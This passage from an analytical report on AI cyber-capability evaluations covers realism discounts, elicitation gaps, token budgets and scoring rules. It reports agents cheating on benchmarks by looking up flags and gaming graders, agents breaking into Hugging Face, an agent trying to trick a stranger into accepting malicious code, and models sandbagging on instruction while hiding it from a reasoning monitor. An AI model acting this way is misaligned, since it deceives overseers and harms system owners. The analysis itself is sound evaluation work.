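No developer seems to have changed a realism discount because of any of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a plan to update the company's framework, but does not discuss how to interpret test scores. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it relied on benchmarks and expert tests. The breach influenced Astra's safeguards and the new test of whether models attack things they shouldn't.

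OpenAI did change its view of attackers. In its technical report, it tells organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction. That is a reason to discount scores less on tests where a model works alone, but OpenAI doesn't say how much less or which verdicts the change would affect.

Anthropic and AISI also responded mainly by making their tests safer. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, while keeping tests as realistic as possible. This is the right decision after an agent tried to deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code. But real attackers have the internet, so scores from tests without it will need a larger discount, or at least a different one.

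The evaluators could improve the data without attacking anyone else. Anthropic has the transcripts of its 141,006 runs, and AISI has those of its 122. Both could publish how many real systems their models tried to break into, how far each attempt got and what stopped it. The sample would still be unrepresentative, because it would contain only models that went out of bounds, but it would at least include failed attempts.

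## Whether the discount offsets under-elicitation

Nobody has enough field data to measure the realism discount precisely, but evaluators may not always need a precise figure. If realistic conditions would lower a model's success rate by at least as much as better elicitation would raise it, a model that scores below a capability threshold is in fact below it.

### The condition and a worked example

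Suppose an evaluator can express a capability threshold as a success rate against some kind of real target. None of the frameworks does this, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A below-threshold verdict is then safe only if

measured odds × E ÷ R < threshold odds.

E is the factor by which better elicitation would raise the model's odds of success, and R is the factor by which realistic conditions would lower them. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 30% success rate gives odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Odds are convenient here because multiplying a success rate can push it above 100%. For example, four times 30% is 120%.

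The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Step | Odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in the test | 0.43 | 30% |
| After better elicitation (E = 4) | 1.71 | 63% |
| After a realism gap of R = 4 | 0.43 | 30% |
| After a realism gap of R = 10 instead | 0.17 | 15% |

If the threshold is 40%, the verdict of "below" is correct with either realism gap. Any gap smaller than about 2.6 would make that verdict wrong, even though the measured score was ten points under the threshold.

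The formula simplifies by treating E and R as separate. In the university trial, for example, an evaluator who estimated E from Cybench would have concluded that the choice of agent hardly mattered, but it mattered a lot on the real network.

### How much better elicitation raises scores

The best evidence on E concerns token budgets. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

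Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so further gains get steadily more expensive. But an average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10, and none cost more than $60. A criminal group could afford that, so evaluators can't assume that only a government would pay for large budgets.

AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens "might reach 30% at 50M tokens". These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but such an increase would multiply the odds of success by about eight.

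Small token budgets also hide successes on the longest tasks, which matter most because they most resemble a real intrusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens a model needs for a task rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human time) they complete 80% of the time, rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

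In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on its cyber ranges at 100 million tokens, and expected more gains beyond that. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a newer checkpoint of the model levelled off on The Last Ones before that limit, though it didn't complete every step on average. "Levelled off" here means improving by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at the 50-million-token limit.

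So extra tokens alone might not help the newer checkpoint much on that range, but better tools still could.

Some of these gains may not carry over to real attacks, because AISI's set-up told the models whether they had completed the task. A real attacker doesn't always know this, as ARTEMIS's false reports in the university trial showed. In the paper's other tests, such feedback helped a lot on difficult academic questions but made no significant difference on command-line work. The researchers had no cyber runs without feedback for comparison.

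An agent's tools can matter as much as its token budget. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent, EnIGMA, that keeps a debugger open between commands and summarises long outputs before they fill the model's memory. Without such tools, a model may fail because it loses track of its work, even if it understands the vulnerability.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) collects older examples of under-elicitation. Meta had reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption, two kinds of software flaw. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with what the paper calls straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles from a high-school competition, another team raised a published score of 40% to 92% after five weeks of work.

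The table shows some of these results as odds. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which rose when the model hit turn limits less often.

| What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% | 10 |
| Five weeks of elicitation, InterCode-CTF | 40% | 92% | 17 |
| 2 million to 50 million tokens (AISI's illustration) | 5% | 30% | 8 |
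| Fewer turn limits, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 2 |

A realism gap of 4 would offset only the last of these. The first two probably overstate what a careful developer would miss today, since they concern old models and fairly basic agents. Some of the improvement may come from different models, extra attempts, or tuning an agent to the particular puzzles. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) guards against such tuning by splitting 90 InterCode tasks into 54 for developing the agent and 36 for testing it. Evaluators who want to estimate E should do the same.

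### A correction with a number: refusals in biology tests

OpenAI already makes one numerical correction for under-elicitation. Its models refuse some biology questions, which lowers their scores even if they know the answers, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. The table gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Biology test | Reported score | With refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
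|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |

The correction reverses the result of only the first test. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided 16. It would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold.

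Counting all 16 refused questions as correct is deliberately generous. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological capabilities, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44 (86%), still above the threshold. OpenAI publishes both scores and the threshold, so readers can check this.

The size of the correction varies a lot between models. In February's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had refused or deflected 30% of the questions on the same test, while GPT-5.2-Codex had done so on 0.1%. Using the same adjustment for both models would have been badly wrong for at least one.

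None of the five cases contains a cyber realism discount expressed this way. OpenAI and AISI both warn that their tests are easier than real attacks and that better elicitation could raise the scores, but neither combines the two effects into a corrected score. OpenAI measured how much longer Astra took once a browser's missing protections were restored, but that difference in time can't be applied to a benchmark score.

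The closest thing to a numerical conversion comes from outside these organisations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the risk from attacks without AI, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, then estimates how each factor in the model would change if the attacker had an AI system of a given ability. It represents that ability by the hardest task the system can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

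This produces numbers that others can dispute, which is an improvement on a general warning. But the researchers assume that benchmark performance gives some indication of how much the risk factors rise, and they don't calibrate that step against attacks that used a model with a known score.

Refusals are much easier to quantify than realism, because an evaluator can count the refusals in the transcripts but can't count the alarms a security team would have noticed if the test had included one. The correction for refusals also has an upper limit, which is to score them all as correct answers. A similarly cautious assumption for realism is that R equals one, meaning real targets are no harder than the test. OpenAI in effect acted on this assumption when it applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

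### How many attempts should count

Some of the realism gap comes from the scoring rule rather than the target. OpenAI's Cyber Range counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with an independent 5% chance of success per trial would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56,

or 56%. The scoring rule alone multiplies the odds by about 24, which is more than any of the elicitation gains in the earlier table.

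GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%. A model that succeeded in just under 10% of its trials on every scenario would have the same expected score. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably much more reliable than that on some scenarios and had almost no chance on others, but we can't tell which from the pass rate.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. 56% is about right for someone writing an exploit on a private copy of a program, but the figure is 5% for an intruder whose first mistake gets them locked out.

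OpenAI recognises this difference in CVE-Bench, its test of attacks on web applications, where it scores single attempts because consistency could help a model evade defences that look for large numbers of attacks. The same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to the cyber range, which is meant to represent a whole intrusion. Publishing the success rate per trial alongside the pass rate would let readers use whichever fits the attacker they are worried about.

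The independence assumption can exaggerate the benefit of repeated attempts. On the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9%, presumably on single attempts. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol should have solved about 96% of them at least once in four attempts, but OpenAI reports 68.7%. Sol evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and more attempts help little with the latter.

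Repeated attempts are a form of elicitation, because they reveal things a model can do only occasionally. If an evaluator already counts a task as solved when any of 16 trials succeeds, raising the score by a factor E that includes the benefit of extra attempts would count that benefit twice.

### Leaked answers and broken graders

Cheating can make a score too high even if the test is perfectly realistic. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its evaluations for cheating and published examples in November 2025. It used a language model to flag suspicious transcripts and had people confirm the successful cases.

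On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which the older model o3 did so. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a solution string in a configuration file, where agents found it. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models satisfied the grader without exploiting the intended flaw. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request, but instead kept sending it random data until it stopped responding.

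A real attacker might want to crash a server that way, so this isn't purely an artefact of the test. But flooding an unprotected server takes much less skill than finding a flaw, and many real servers have protection against floods. A later version of CVE-Bench closed some loopholes. OpenAI used version 1.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex and doesn't say in the system card whether it checked the successful runs for shortcuts.

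CAISI says successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. Three leaked answers could add at most 7.5 percentage points to a score on Cybench's 40 tasks. If the true score was 40%, that would multiply the odds of success by about 1.4, which is small compared with most of the elicitation gains above. But cheating can have a much larger effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most had already obtained the correct flags for their test tasks by cheating.

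Evaluators should remove successes that relied on leaked answers from the measured score before applying R. Otherwise they may treat a leaked answer as evidence of a skill that would work less often against a defended network, when it may show no hacking skill.

Internet access makes the correction harder because it affects both errors. It lets a model look up documentation and tools, as an attacker would, but also the answers. OpenAI kept the environment offline when it ran ExploitGym on Astra, partly to reduce cheating. That makes the successes more trustworthy, but some of the failures might have been successes with a search engine.

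### Counting the same gap twice

A pass mark may already include a realism discount. Suppose an evaluator believes that R is 4 and would worry about a model that succeeds against 15% of real targets. The evaluator multiplies the odds for 15% by four and sets the pass mark at the corresponding score, about 41%.

A model then scores 45%. The evaluator could compare 45% with the pass mark of 41%, or convert the score to a real-world success rate of about 17% and compare that with 15%. Either way, the model is above the threshold. But if the evaluator lowers the score to 17% because real targets are harder, and then compares it with the pass mark of 41%, they have applied the same discount twice and the model will look far below the threshold.

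OpenAI's "necessary but not sufficient" rule for GPT-5.3-Codex could discount benchmark scores twice if the company had already set its unpublished pass marks high to allow for easy tests. If it hadn't, the rule makes sense. Discounting twice would have done no harm in February, but it could matter if the company used the same reasoning to rule out High capability.

Evaluators can also double count when they estimate R from field trials. If a badly designed agent does well on puzzles and poorly on a real network, the difference reflects both the agent's shortcomings and the network's difficulty. For example, CyAgent stopped early in the university trial, so an evaluator who attributed its whole shortfall to realism would get an R that is too large for an attacker with a better agent.

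### Why the balance may shift as models improve

A discount that offset under-elicitation in last year's models may not do so for this year's. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed token budget hides more of their ability. The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The Decoder reports that AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber time horizons falls from 67–91 days to 40–50 days when the budget rises to 50 million tokens.

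In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, but sees no consistent trend in how much models gain per token. If the same is true of cyber tasks, newer models might not gain more than older ones from the same increase in tokens. But a budget large enough for an old model could still be too small for a new one.

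Poor tools may now lower scores by less than they did in 2025. According to the penetration-testing survey, better management of a model's memory can overcome some current limits, and the remaining gap on CTFs increasingly reflects the model's reasoning.

Deliberate underperformance could have the opposite effect. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous topics, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which cuts the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This shows that an evaluator could miss a shortfall of that size, but not that either model underperforms on its own initiative, since both were following instructions.

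The realism gap seems to be falling for at least some targets, as the Astra models' success on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range suggests.

Under-elicitation is harder to detect when a benchmark is saturated. A model that scores 97% on a test can gain at most three points from better elicitation, however much the same improvement would help against a harder target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says CTFs may be approaching saturation and recommends environments with active defenders. These would help measure R directly and leave room for better elicitation to raise the score.

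### Relying on the offset

One reasonable argument for relying on the offset is that most attackers won't get the best possible performance from a model either. A developer can switch off refusals and choose the best tools, while an attacker using the public version has to get past the safeguards without losing their account. Measured performance may therefore be only slightly below what a typical attacker could achieve, or even above it.

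Realistic defences have also sometimes had a very large effect. Claude Opus 5, for example, completed no attacks on AISI's range with basic protection. An evaluator who corrected for under-elicitation but ignored such results would restrict some models unnecessarily.

Two large, uncertain corrections in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. If E could be anywhere from 2 to 17, as in the earlier table, and R anywhere from 1 to 20, a measured success rate of 30% could correspond to a real one as low as 4% or as high as 88%. The verdict would be just as uncertain even if taking the middle of each range gave a score close to the measured one.

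Attackers can also choose their conditions. A capable group will use the best agent it can find and look for the most poorly defended targets, so it will have a high E and a low R together. An offset may describe the average attacker well, but a safety framework is mostly concerned with the attackers who do the most damage.

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so E can grow after the evaluator has reached a verdict. The InterCode result took only five weeks. A developer can then tighten access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights anyone can download.

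The case against seems stronger when the verdict is that a model is safe to release widely. Evaluators can reduce E without first measuring R, which is harder. They can raise the token budget until the score stops improving, try several agents, and publish the results at each budget. This would shrink the remaining elicitation shortfall, and evaluators could no longer use an unmeasured realism discount to excuse a test that stopped too early. AISI is already trying to work out the smallest budget that would be informative.
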